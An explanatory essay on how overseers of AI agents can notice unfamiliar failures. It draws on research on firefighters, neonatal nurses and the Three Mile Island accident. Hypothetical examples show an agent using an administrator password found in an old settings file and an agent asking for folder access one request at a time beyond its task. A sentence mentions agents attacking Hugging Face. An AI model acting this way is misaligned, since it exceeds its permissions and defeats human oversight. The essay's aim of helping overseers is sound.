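# How human overseers can anticipate novel failures of autonomous AI agents

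## What overseers of AI agents are asked to foresee

An AI agent is a computer system that turns a goal into a plan and carries it out with tools such as code, files and web access. People now use agents to write software, answer email and buy things. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. While a chatbot stops after it answers, an agent runs in a loop. The model writes a step, ordinary software executes it, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. The loop ends when the model reports that the job is finished or a person halts it, which may take a minute or several days.

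The person who sets an agent's goal does not choose the steps the agent takes to reach it. Suppose a shop asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from a customer database. The agent inspects the tables, writes a script that merges entries with the same name and address, tests it on a hundred rows and then runs it on all of them. The script might merge the entries of a father and son who share a name and a house. Or the database might reject the change, and the agent might find an administrator's password in an old settings file and use it to continue. Nobody asked for either action, and the agent's final message would be "duplicates removed" in both cases.

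An overseer is the person whose job is to notice and stop such failures. This may be the user who gave the order, a colleague who reviews the work, or someone who only monitors the agent. Overseers can do this in four ways. They can set limits beforehand, for instance by giving the agent a copy of the database and no access to settings files. They can require the agent to wait for approval before running certain commands. They can follow the trace (the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and, where visible, its written reasoning) while the agent runs, and stop it if something looks wrong. And they can audit the run afterwards, which is too late to prevent an error like the merging of the father's and son's records but may prevent the same error for another customer.

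The person who sets limits needs the most imagination, because they have to think of the settings file before any agent has opened it. An approver can look at a specific command but must work out what it will do to the rest of the system. Someone watching a live trace sees more of what the agent has done but has less time. An auditor has the most evidence but is the least able to prevent a failure. All four need to see what could go wrong, or at least that something is going wrong. The best-known account of how people do this comes from a study of firefighters.

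### Recognition-primed decisions

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 American fire commanders, with 23 years' experience on average, about incidents that had tested them. After each commander had told the whole story, the interviewers went back over it along a timeline. Across all the interviews, they identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At 127 of them, the commander saw the situation as typical and did the typical thing, usually in under a minute. Many commanders insisted that they had not made a decision at all. The researchers found signs of side-by-side comparison at fewer than 12 per cent of the points. They had expected commanders to weigh two options against each other, and thought even that a radical guess, because textbook decision theory has people compare many.

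The recognition-primed decision model came from these interviews, and the psychologist Gary Klein has refined it since. In Klein (2008), a person first registers whether a situation is familiar. If it is, they recognise which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic, and what people usually do. They then imagine taking that usual action. If it works in their imagination, they carry it out. If it nearly works, they adjust it, and if it fails, they move to the next most typical action. When the situation is unfamiliar, or events break their expectations, they look for more information and reassess. This process draws on a pattern library, which Klein calls a "repertoire of patterns". It is a store of past situations, with their cues and outcomes, that an experienced person uses to recognise a new one.

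One rescue in the 1988 study shows both the speed of the method and its limits. A semi-conscious woman hung face down from the metal supports of a road sign below a highway overpass. The commander imagined fitting the standard harness and saw that it fastens from the front, so the crew would have to turn her, endangering her and themselves. He rejected a strap, another standard device, for the same reason. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind with one buckle, and called for one. The search took less than a minute. But he hadn't considered that ladder belts fit sturdy people in thick coats, and the woman was slender. She slipped through the belt and fell, and luckily a second crew on a ladder underneath caught her. Only afterwards did the commander realize that a plain rope around her wrists would have worked.

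Klein and colleagues offered their interviews with commanders as a source of hypotheses, not as firm proof of this model. The commanders were reconstructing their thoughts from memory, in some cases years later. The researchers inferred many of the alternative options themselves and did not formally check whether two people would code the same interview alike. They also studied how commanders decided, not whether they decided well. A later experiment with chess players, which Klein describes, gave the model better support. The first moves that occurred to the players were much better than chance would predict, as the model implies. This is good evidence that recognition produces workable first ideas in chess, where every legal move is known.

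### Preparing is different from predicting

Overseers have to look ahead as well as recognize what is in front of them. Klein calls this skill anticipatory thinking, which means looking for events that could upset a plan and preparing for them. *Forecasting and Anticipatory Thinking* (2018), the National Academies' record of a workshop for the US intelligence community, reports how Klein distinguishes it from forecasting. Forecasters try to say what will happen, while anticipatory thinking means preparing for what might happen, especially unlikely events that would do great damage. In *Challenges for Engaging in Anticipatory Thinking*, the slides for the workshop talk, Klein (2018) calls it "gambling with directed attention". Choosing what to watch is a gamble because attention given to one threat is not available for another.

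An example shows why the difference matters. At the same workshop, the psychologist Barbara Mellers described forecasting tournaments that used the Brier score, a measure of accuracy on which 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. If an agent wrongly deletes something in one run out of 200, a forecaster who always puts the chance at zero scores 0 on 199 runs and 2 on the other, an average of 0.01. A forecaster who always gives the true chance, 0.5 per cent, averages 0.00995. Their scores are almost identical, and neither has prepared for the deletion by making a backup. An organisation that judged its overseers by how often their expectations came true would reward those who never expected a failure.

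Anticipation also helps people notice when something expected fails to happen, a skill that Klein stressed at the workshop. One of the 1988 incidents is an example. At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke and waited for it to turn white, which should happen within 30 to 60 seconds if the water is reaching the base of the fire. The smoke stayed dark, so he concluded that the fire was burning somewhere further in. He could conclude this only because he expected a specific change within a specific time. Similarly, an overseer who has no idea what an agent's trace should contain by the tenth step will not notice when something is missing from it.

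### When the failure is in nobody's library

According to Klein, such expectations come mostly from experience. If foresight depends on recognizing learned patterns, people who have learned few should foresee badly, and a failure nobody has met should surprise everyone. Klein (1995) gives some support for the first prediction in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*. He reviewed 25 poor decisions and found that lack of experience was by far the most common reason. The sample is small, and he does not explain in the talk how he sorted the cases.

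A failure can be new in three different senses, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

A failure can be new to one overseer but well known to colleagues. For example, a roof that is about to give way feels spongy underfoot, but to an inexperienced firefighter all roofs can feel spongy. The newcomer can learn the difference by walking on enough roofs with someone in the same fire company who already knows it.

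A failure can be new to the organisation but familiar to outsiders. The 1988 study describes a fire at an oil pumping station, where a tank ruptured and burned with flames more than 50 feet high. Six small-town fire companies responded, and none had seen anything like it. The site had no water and very little foam. Commanders who would have understood a house fire immediately argued over options for two days and spent the third only planning. The fire took a week to contain, and they succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

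A situation can also be new to everyone. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. No fire chief anywhere had experience of such fires to draw on, and there was no expert to consult.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. ETHOS's *Looking for Trouble* (2010), an essay on how governments spot crises, contrasts recurring dangers such as asteroid strikes with first-of-a-kind ones such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis that began in 2007. Housing bubbles, weak regulation and faulty risk analysis were all familiar before 2007, and people had commented on each of them at the time, but the combination was new. The essay adds that in such cases a few people did give warning and others ignored them. However, people looking back notice the warnings that came true, and ETHOS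 concedes that those who speculate freely about threats will often be wrong. Still, before anyone declares an AI failure unforeseeable, it is useful to check which parts of it somebody had already seen. This includes the break-in of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

A pattern library can also help with a failure it does not contain. In another of the 1988 incidents, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the base of the fire at the back, with less effect than he expected. The house was also growing very hot and quiet. He could not explain this, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire had been in the basement, a possibility he had never considered. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues inferred that he had reacted to a mismatch, since heat, noise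 and the effect of water normally go together. The patterns he knew did not include this danger, but they were enough for him to recognize that this was no ordinary house fire and act. However, only three of the 156 decision points were of this type, and a study of memorable incidents will miss evacuations that proved needless.

### When intuition deserves trust

An overseer's feeling that something is wrong, or that all is well, may reflect skill or noise. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines how to tell the difference. Although Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, and Klein had spent his on experts who get it right, they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next. The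 person must also have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Firefighting largely meets both conditions, and so does the work of nurses who spot infections in newborns before blood tests do. Picking individual stocks fails the first, because the price already reflects any public information that would help. Poker is regular enough to qualify, because good bets pay off over time even though many lose. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease he was predicting.

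Confidence can't substitute for the two conditions, because a lucky guess and a skilled judgement feel the same to the person making them. Skill also varies across the tasks within a job. Auditors, for example, may be expert with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud, and neither they nor their clients can easily see where the expertise stops.

Kahneman and Klein still disagree about how much trust experts deserve. When a professional meets an unfamiliar case, Klein thinks of the physician who realises that the symptoms fit no known category and starts a deliberate search, while Kahneman thinks of the professional who carries on just as confidently into a task where the old knowledge doesn't work. They also disagree about formal methods. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which mechanical rules beat human judges in 63, roughly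 tied in 65 and lost in 8. Kahneman tends to see resistance to such rules as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees in it reasons to doubt the rules. Their shared findings suggest that an experienced overseer's alarm about an unfamiliar case deserves more weight than the same person's reassurance, because people can be good at detecting a broken pattern in the world but are poor at judging where their own confidence comes from. Both want people to supervise the algorithms that replace human judgement, and both accept the evidence that people grow more passive and less watchful once an algorithm is in charge.

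Supervising AI agents seems to meet the two conditions only in part. Overseers can learn some regularities, since agents leave traces and certain mistakes recur, but a developer can replace the underlying model within months, and the cues may change with it. The lack of feedback looks like the bigger problem. Most of what an overseer approves does no visible harm, and an error like the merged father and son may come to light a year later or never, so a person can approve thousands of actions without finding out which approvals were mistakes.

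## How nurses and fire commanders notice trouble early

An overseer has to become uneasy before they can decide what to do about a failure. Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004), in *Problem detection*, studied the moment when a person first becomes concerned that events are taking an unexpected and undesirable turn. This concern can come well before a diagnosis, since a nurse may be sure that a baby is in trouble without knowing which illness it has. Laboratory research on problem solving often skips this moment because the experimenter gives people the problem, whereas someone watching an AI agent has to discover that there is one.

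### Where the cases came from

Klein and colleagues went back to more than 1,000 accounts of incidents from their earlier studies. The interviewees included 19 nurses in neonatal intensive care, 37 weather forecasters, some naval officers and the 26 fire commanders of the 1988 study. The researchers also held eight new interviews with people in two jobs where somebody has to realise that the current plan is no longer safe. Five were wildland fire commanders who had recently needed to retreat to a safety zone, and three were surgeons who remove gallbladders through tiny incisions using a camera and sometimes have to switch to a large incision.

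The interviews followed the critical decision method, which takes an interviewee through one difficult incident along a timeline, as in the 1988 study. For each judgement, the interviewer asks what the person saw and knew, and then asks hypothetical questions, such as what a less experienced person might have done. Interviewers avoid asking why people decided as they did.

Like the fire commanders' accounts, these are weakened by their reliance on memory, and the researchers also chose which stories to study. For a conference version of the work, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) selected 52 incidents because they involved problem detection, and the later article concentrates on hard cases with subtle signs. The researchers did not code the accounts or count how often each kind of event occurred, and they offer their conclusions as hypotheses. The cases can therefore show how a person might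 notice trouble early, but not how often people do, or how often equally strong unease is followed by no problem at all.

### The instructor and the trainee

In the central case, a baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An experienced nurse was supervising a new nurse near the end of her training, who did most of the hands-on care. Towards the end of a shift, the instructor walked past the incubator and the baby caught her eye. His colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. She saw on the chart that his temperature was unstable. His heel was still bleeding several minutes after it had been pricked for a blood sample. She asked the trainee how he was doing, and the trainee said he seemed kind of sleepy. The instructor went straight to the doctor and told him they were "in big trouble". The doctor started antibiotics immediately and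 ordered cultures to look for an infection.

The trainee had the same facts. She had noticed that the baby's temperature was dropping and had turned up the heat in the incubator, which was a reasonable response to a cold baby. But the temperature had fallen at each of four readings, and she did not see what the trend meant. The instructor considered the falling temperature together with the baby's colour, sleepiness and bleeding, and concluded that the baby was ill.

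Overseers of AI agents can easily make the trainee's mistake. Suppose an agent reports that it lacks permission to read a folder, and the overseer grants it. The agent then asks for access to three more folders, one at a time. Each approval solves the problem in the latest message, but an overseer who looks at all four requests together may see that the agent has gone far beyond its task.

### Whether warning signs simply add up

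Cowan published the most complete earlier theory of problem detection in a management journal in 1986. In Cowan's model, differences between what a person wants and what they observe build up, at first unnoticed. When the total passes a threshold, the person notices and then decides whether the situation is a problem. On this view, the odd colour, the falling temperature and the bleeding heel each added a little to the instructor's concern until it was enough to act on. Cowan did not base the model on data about real incidents.

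Klein and colleagues disagree with it. They think people are alerted mostly by differences from what they expected, and less by differences from what they wanted. A fire commander doesn't want flames but expects them in a burning building, and is surprised when the smoke stays dark after a minute of water. They also argue that someone has to recognize a discrepancy before it can be added to others. The trainee had four temperature readings but saw no discrepancy, because her explanation covered all of them.

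Their third objection is that small warning signs can make people more confident in a mistaken view. Someone who has explained away five oddities may dismiss the sixth more easily because they have had practice. Cowan's model implies that doubt grows steadily, whereas Klein and colleagues expect a long period of resistance followed by a sudden change of mind. They suggest testing whether decisive contrary evidence has less effect on people who have first seen a series of minor anomalies they could explain away. They had not run the experiment and call the idea speculation.

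Their own account relies on the concept of a frame, which is the story a person currently uses to explain what they see. People build a frame from the evidence, but the frame also affects what they treat as evidence and where they look next. Detecting a problem means starting to doubt the frame. Sometimes a blatant event forces this doubt. In one naval exercise, a ship's commander expected a raid by about 40 aircraft and took six incoming planes for its first wave. He sent aircraft that shot down all six. Then more than 30 planes appeared from another direction, and it was obvious that the six had been a decoy. Anyone could have spotted the second group on radar, but it was hard to doubt the frame before then because the six planes had fitted the commander's expectations so well.

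In subtle cases, Klein and colleagues think that noticing the cue and changing the frame may be a single act. They believe the instructor saw the mottled skin straight away as belonging to a baby who might be ill, without first wondering what it meant and deciding to investigate. This seems circular, because she would have had to recognise the problem in order to recognise its sign, but they reply that it is puzzling only if we assume that perception runs in one direction, from raw sensation to conclusion. The instructor already knew what sepsis looks like and was watching for sick babies, so the alternative frame was available when she glanced at the incubator.

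An interview can't settle this, because nobody can recall the order of events within a single glance. Another of their cases also fits Cowan's model fairly well. A nurse caring for a baby born at 25 or 26 weeks noticed fine tremors on one side of his body. She suspected seizures and told the charge nurse, but the doctors disagreed. The next night the tremors were stronger and more frequent, and his blood oxygen dropped with each one. His tongue was also moving in what looked like a mild sucking reflex, which babies that premature do not normally have. On the third night she convinced a physician, and tests found severe bleeding. The baby received medication, the seizures stopped, and he eventually went home with no damage.

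The nurse suspected the truth on the first night from one subtle sign, but the physician was convinced only after two more nights of evidence. Klein and colleagues concede that concern triggered by several anomalies is consistent with Cowan's model, but then write that none of their cases fits it. Perhaps both accounts are partly right. An expert may see the pattern at once, while colleagues who miss it need evidence to accumulate. An overseer who has to persuade a manager to halt a profitable agent may be in the nurse's position.

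### What a more systematic nurse study found

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the same interview method but coded and counted the answers. The study was about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of newborns that kills 20 to 40 per cent of those who develop it. Fourteen of the nurses averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care, and five had about two. Militello asked them for a case in which they had suspected the disease and been right, then a false alarm, and then a case they had missed or mistaken for something else. The researchers divided the stories into 117 changes in a nurse's assessment. Two people independently coded a sample of 24 changes, and agreed well on which cues were present and how worried the nurse was, but less well on what the nurse did.

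Nearly every sign of the disease has an innocent explanation when it occurs alone. A swollen belly, for example, may only mean that the baby's gut is immature. Militello worked out from the interviews how nurses deal with this. After seeing one or two early signs in the gut, they begin to suspect the disease and look for signs of infection elsewhere, such as a change in colour or activity. If they find two or more gut signs as well as signs of infection, they usually alert a doctor or the charge nurse. If they see a late sign, such as a discoloured belly, they call the doctor immediately.

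This looks more like Cowan's threshold than the sepsis case did, because the number of signs clearly matters. But the nurses also had to know which signs belong together and which come early. The nursing textbooks that Militello consulted often listed the signs without separating early from late. The nurses knew from experience what to look for next, which made the later signs easier to find.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the more and less experienced nurses. Two years on the job may be enough to learn these strategies, which would be encouraging for training overseers. But the less experienced group had only five nurses, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. We also can't learn from the study how often nurses' hunches are wrong. Militello asked for false alarms but does not report separate results for them. Even a count would not give the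 rate on the ward, because nurses supplied each kind of story on request.

### From fault to symptom to sensor

A fault is an event that threatens to block the intended outcome. People rarely see one directly. Klein and colleagues describe a chain in which a fault produces symptoms, and a sensor has to register them before a person can respond. The sensor may be a gauge, a computer display, a colleague or the person's own eyes. Detection can fail at any point in the chain. People can also detect a potential fault, such as a smaller margin of safety. For example, a rising wind puts wildland firefighters at greater risk even when no flames are near them.

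Some symptoms are hard to notice because they develop slowly and each looks harmless by itself, and others because they consist of something that doesn't happen. During the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of an American cruiser received a report that Iraqi forces had fired an Exocet anti-ship missile in his general direction. He prepared his crew to defend the ship, but then realised that no other ship in the area was sending messages about a missile. If it were real, they should all have been detecting it and warning each other. He concluded that the report was probably wrong, which it was, and turned most of his attention to other matters but kept his defences up.

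The silence was informative only because the commander knew that the other ships would have seen a missile and reported it. An overseer who hears nothing from a monitoring program should likewise ask whether the program would have detected and reported a problem. If it checks only for deleted files, its silence is no evidence that the agent hasn't emailed a customer list to a stranger. Klein and colleagues describe a temperature probe that registers nothing above 150°F, so it can't show that the true temperature has reached 500°F. Sensors can also be in the wrong place, update too slowly, take too much effort to use, or fail so often that people stop believing them.

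One nurse was right to distrust a sensor. A large newborn arrived on her unit after almost two hours with the mother, an hour longer than normal. The baby was pale and sweating, and a hand or foot shook when she moved. A quick test strip showed her blood sugar was between 45 and 90, and only a result below 45 would have been critical. The nurse didn't believe it, because the baby looked as if she had low blood sugar, which is more common in big babies. She repeated the test several times and wondered whether the strips were faulty or she was using them incorrectly. When someone from the laboratory came to the unit on another errand, the nurse asked them to run a proper blood test, which showed a level of 25.

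The nurse held on to her view and explained away several contrary results, which is also how fixation works in the disasters discussed in the next section. She turned out to be right, but she could not have known that beforehand, so the story doesn't show that stubbornness is a virtue. Her good decision was to get a second measurement that didn't depend on the first. Repeating the strip was of little use, since the same defect or mistake could have spoiled every reading. Asking an agent whether it is sure that it removed only duplicates is like repeating the strip. A separate query that lists the merged customers whose dates of birth differ would be more informative.

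An automated system can also make early signs of trouble harder to notice. Klein and colleagues warn that if a system detects early signs of danger but doesn't announce them, a problem that developed slowly will look like a sudden emergency. An agent that works around ten errors and mentions only the eleventh would have this effect. Klein and colleagues also hypothesise that people who receive a computer's assessment of a situation will be slower to notice early signs of trouble than people who had to assess it themselves. If so, overseers who read only an agent's summaries will notice trouble later, even when every summary is accurate.

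### Expertise, stance and attention

Even when the sensors work, two people can look at the same display and only one will worry. Klein and colleagues attribute this mainly to expertise, stance and attention.

Expertise includes the ability to see fine differences, but in most of their cases the less experienced person already had this ability. The trainee could probably have told mottled skin from normal skin if asked, but she lacked a sense of which changes go together and what should happen next. Experts also know how their instruments fail. In a nuclear power plant, some equipment is usually broken and waiting for the next shutdown, so operators can't interpret a reading unless they know what is out of order. The researchers also cite an experiment in which airline pilots in simulators had to accept or reject an automated system's recommendations. The pilots often failed to spot recommendations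 that conflicted with safe flight because they could not foresee how these would affect the aircraft's later configuration.

Experience can make detection worse, because experts have more ways to explain away an inconvenient fact. In studies of control rooms, the person who spotted the problem was often a newcomer who had not shared the team's earlier assumptions. *Gary Klein's Sources of Power* (Collins, 2019) reports that in Klein's review of 25 poor decisions, most of which he attributed to inexperience, the third most common cause was that the person had noticed a problem and explained it away. It may therefore help to show an agent's trace to someone who has not been following the run and has no stake in the current explanation.

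Stance is the attitude a person brings to monitoring. It ranges from denying that anything could go wrong, through confidence and alertness, to overreacting to every small change. Skilled weather forecasters start work by looking for the "problem of the day", the unsettled weather that will need watching. Less skilled ones often only try to make the best estimate. In the sepsis case, the instructor was looking for babies in trouble, while the trainee was doing her job of monitoring and recording.

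Klein and colleagues report that nurses were vigilant in half of the neonatal cases. This is weak evidence that vigilance helps, because nurses presumably managed or failed without it in the other half, and the researchers do not say how often vigilant nurses missed something or raised a false alarm. They suggest that others run experiments that vary stance, expertise and attention. Until someone does, "look for trouble" is plausible advice that may cause an unknown number of needless stops.

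Expertise and stance both work partly by directing attention. People can miss something in front of them if they do not expect it or are busy with another task. An overseer focused on whether an agent's code runs may scroll past a line that turns off a security check.

Collins has a broader complaint about this kind of research. Klein shows that experts see things that novices miss, but it is easy to do better than a novice who is completely lost. Collins thinks it might be better to compare experts with a simple statistical rule or with someone who has had basic training. In the sepsis case, a chart that flagged any baby whose temperature had fallen at several readings in a row would also have raised the alarm. Such a rule would be inexpensive and unaffected by fatigue, but somebody has to know in advance that falling temperatures matter, and people don't know the equivalent warning signs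 for an unfamiliar failure.

### When no past case matches

Two stories from the 1988 study show different ways to become alarmed. At an apartment fire, a commander saw a billboard near the roof and remembered an earlier fire where a billboard had fallen, so he ordered the crowd to move back. The firefighter who evacuated the house with the hidden basement fire had no similar case to remember, but was alarmed because the fire didn't behave as expected for a house fire.

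The basement story is the best illustration of how someone might detect a failure that is new to them, so the quality of the evidence matters. The firefighter, a captain, told it ten years after the event, and Klein and colleagues' report contains two versions. In the main text, the floor collapsed within a minute after the crew had evacuated. In the detailed account at the back, the captain was still inside. As the crew left, they shouted that a man called Jack was missing. The captain had sent Jack out to rest, but the crew didn't know this, and in the confusion he believed them and stayed. He was at a window asking about Jack when the floor of the next room fell in, and he jumped out.

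The story has changed further in the retelling. Huder's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* makes the captain a lieutenant and has the whole crew back together outside a minute before the collapse. The cues, the unexplained order to leave, and the collapse are the same in all three versions. The tidier versions leave out that the captain sensed the danger correctly and nearly died anyway, because his crew had lost track of one man. They also leave out that he habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open, which let him feel the heat and notice the quiet.

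Violated expectations can therefore alert people to a danger they have never met, but they don't always. The trainee nurse also saw something that should not have happened, a baby getting colder in a heated incubator. She thought the baby was just cold, so she was not alarmed. The captain left because he had no explanation for what was happening. On this reading, overseers are most likely to miss unfamiliar failures that resemble a minor, everyday fault. This is a serious problem with AI agents because failed commands, retries and missing permissions are routine in software, and almost any anomaly in a trace could be one of them.

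Two people in the new interviews had found a partial answer. A wildland firefighter said that when things go more slowly than expected, he sets "an egg timer in my mind", and withdraws if conditions are still getting worse when it runs out. A surgeon said the team would switch to open surgery if they had not positively identified a particular duct within another five minutes. Both set a time limit for confirming their current explanation, so they could change course without having to work out what was wrong.

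The same approach could have helped the trainee. If the baby was just cold, turning up the heat should have warmed him. It's unclear from the account at which reading she did this, but any later drop in his temperature was evidence against her explanation, just as the water's failure to put out the captain's fire was evidence against an ordinary house fire. An overseer can apply this test without knowing what the real failure is. When an agent says that a script failed because of a temporary network error, the overseer can allow one retry and decide beforehand to end the run if the retry fails too.

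## Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX

The trainee nurse in the sepsis case missed the illness because she already had an everyday explanation for a cold baby. In 1979, the operators of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania also relied on a familiar explanation that didn't fit, and about half of the reactor core melted. The pilots of a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018 had no explanation, because nobody had told them about the software that was pushing their plane's nose down. Five months later, a second 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, although Boeing had by then warned airlines about the failure.

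### The valve that stayed open

In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. A tank called the pressurizer connects to this water circuit and normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. The operators had no gauge for how much water covered the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer. That level is a good guide only while the rest of the circuit is full of liquid.

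Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, some pumps in a separate part of the plant stopped, and the reactor's water began to heat up and expand. A relief valve on the pressurizer opened to release the excess pressure. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, though radioactive decay in the core still produced about 6 per cent of the earlier heat. All this was normal. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the event, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost more than a third of its cooling water.

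The operators thought the valve had shut because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electric power that opened it. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, so the people who added it knew about the failure and still chose a signal that couldn't reveal it. Messages from software tools often have the same weakness. When a mail program returns "sent" to an AI agent, the program may only have accepted the message, so an overseer has to check elsewhere whether the right customer received it.

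Two minutes into the accident, the pressure dropped sharply and two emergency pumps automatically began to add about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The water level in the pressurizer kept rising. The operators had learned in training never to let the system "go solid", which means filling it completely with water and losing the steam cushion, because the pressure then becomes hard to control and the equipment may be damaged. Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, concluded that the emergency pumps were adding too much water. He turned one off and cut the other back to less than 100 gallons a minute.

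The water in the reactor soon began to boil. Steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the water covering the core fell. The operators took the high level as further evidence that the system was overfilled and started to drain water. Their rule about going solid was reasonable for the situations they had trained for, but here it led them to remove water when the core needed more.

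### How the crew explained the warning signs

The crew noticed many of the signs of a leak. According to one written procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the pipe beyond the relief valve meant the valve was open. But readings from the pipe had been close to 200°F for some time, because one of the valves leaked slightly. The recorded temperature reached 285°F, but the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of around 230°F that morning and thought the pipe was still cooling down after the valve had briefly opened.

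At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump, the pit that collects leaks at the bottom of the reactor building. A colleague then told Frederick by phone that the water there was more than six feet deep, and the control room computer showed the same depth. Frederick didn't know where the water came from, and recommended turning off the sump pumps to avoid pumping possibly radioactive water out of the building. When the temperature and pressure in the building rose, the crew switched on cooling equipment and fans. After five o'clock the main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the crew shut them down to protect them. Each response dealt with the latest symptom, much as the trainee nurse had turned up the heat in the incubator.

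The control room made it hard to do better. About 100 alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, the other operator, later told the presidential commission on the accident that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel". There was also a second fault, in that two valves that should have let emergency water reach the steam generators had been left closed or closed by mistake. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed this. Faust found and opened the valves after eight minutes. The delay didn't significantly affect the outcome, but it added to the confusion. Klein and colleagues warn that when a system has several faults, people may attribute every symptom to the first one they find. An overseer who has just fixed a real mistake by an agent should therefore check whether that mistake explains everything odd in the trace.

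It's easy to list these signs now, because we know which ones mattered. *Behind Human Error*, a 1994 review by the engineer and psychologist David Woods and colleagues, points out that there is no neutral way to decide afterwards when a sign "should" have alerted someone. The pipe did run hot on ordinary days. But the crew also saw a very high pressurizer level together with low pressure, the one contradiction that ordinary operation didn't explain.

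### A lesson that stayed in Ohio

The crew said afterwards that this combination of events was new to them, and that they had not met it in simulator training either. But other operators had experienced it on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open and stopped the leak by closing a backup valve, called the block valve. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power and suffered no serious damage.

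In a memo of February 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core. He asked the company to tell operators when it was safe to cut back the emergency pumps. Staff in another department worried that operators who followed the new instructions might let the system go solid. The company had not settled the question by March 1979, and neither it nor the US nuclear regulator had sent the instructions to other plants. Concern about going solid had therefore delayed instructions that might have kept the same concern from misleading the operators at Three Mile Island.

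Better imagination might have helped the control room crew, but a warning could have spared them the need for it. The commission found that relief valves had stuck open nine times before at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and that the manufacturer had not told its customers. A company that runs AI agents may depend just as much on what the developer and other customers choose to tell it.

### Fixation and its forms

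*Behind Human Error* uses Three Mile Island as an example of fixation, which means holding on to an explanation and dismissing the evidence against it. The first explanation is usually sensible given what people know at the time, but they fail to revise it as new evidence arrives. The book counts an episode as fixation only if the person persists over time and had cues that could have changed their mind. Someone who lacks the knowledge to interpret the cues is not fixated. By that standard, Three Mile Island was partly fixation and partly a failure of training, since the commission thought the operators had never properly learned to recognise this kind of leak.

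Véronique De Keyser and Woods described three forms of fixation in 1990. In "this and nothing else", people stick to one explanation or strategy and may keep repeating the same action even though they can see it isn't working. In "everything but that", they try many explanations but never consider the right one, so their actions look incoherent. In "everything is O.K.", they don't take signs of trouble at face value, so they don't react to them.

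*On Reducing Fixation Errors*, published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), describes medical cases of two of the forms. In one, a child accidentally received a fluid with ten times the prescribed concentration of potassium. The child's heart stopped, and the team looked for causes without considering excess potassium. In the other, a man's lungs were hard to inflate after a doctor had placed a breathing tube. The team decided that his airways had tightened and considered no other cause. An overseer might make the first team's error by blaming the network, the model and the password in turn when the real trouble is a corrupted file, and the second team's by rerunning the agent five times with slightly different instructions.

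Some problems, called garden-path problems, can lead people to fixate on a wrong answer because the early cues point strongly to it, while the later cues that point to the right answer are weaker. According to Klein and colleagues, the psychologist Paul Feltovich studied pediatric cardiologists working on such a problem and documented their "knowledge shields", the arguments people use to explain away signs that they are mistaken. Zewe's remarks about the hot pipe fit this description well. He had one reason why it was always hot and another why it would be especially hot that morning. Both were plausible, and both drew on knowledge of the plant that a beginner would not have had.

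*LCS*, an earlier study by Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues of how medical knowledge develops with experience, suggests one defence. People ranging from students to highly experienced specialists diagnosed cases aloud, and each case first led them towards a wrong diagnosis. The title stands for "logical competitor set", a group of diseases that disturb the body in similar ways and could each plausibly explain the case. Experts tended to think of diseases in such groups, so they had alternatives ready when their first idea failed. At Three Mile Island, a crew that had learned "overfilled" and "boiling" as two possible reasons for a high pressurizer level could have checked the pressure to choose between them. When an agent reports a missing permission, the competing explanations might be that an administrator left it out by mistake, or that it was withheld deliberately and the agent is trying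 to get around the restriction.

Telling overseers to take every discrepancy seriously would be a mistake, because many alarms are false. *Behind Human Error* notes that someone whose attention jumps to each new signal may never form a coherent picture. It adds that hardly anyone had studied how skilled people balance responding to new signals with staying focused.

### When fresh eyes help

Around six in the morning, four managers and advisers discussed the accident by telephone. One of them, Leland Rogers, the manufacturer's representative at the site, asked whether the crew had shut the block valve. Someone went to find out and reported that it was shut. The operators closed it at 6:22. The commission could not establish whether Rogers's question prompted them to do so. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, but also that the crew closed the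 valve because they could think of nothing else to try.

Even after the valve was closed, not everyone understood the accident. The crew waited almost another hour before turning the emergency pumps back up, and then ran them at full flow for only 18 minutes.

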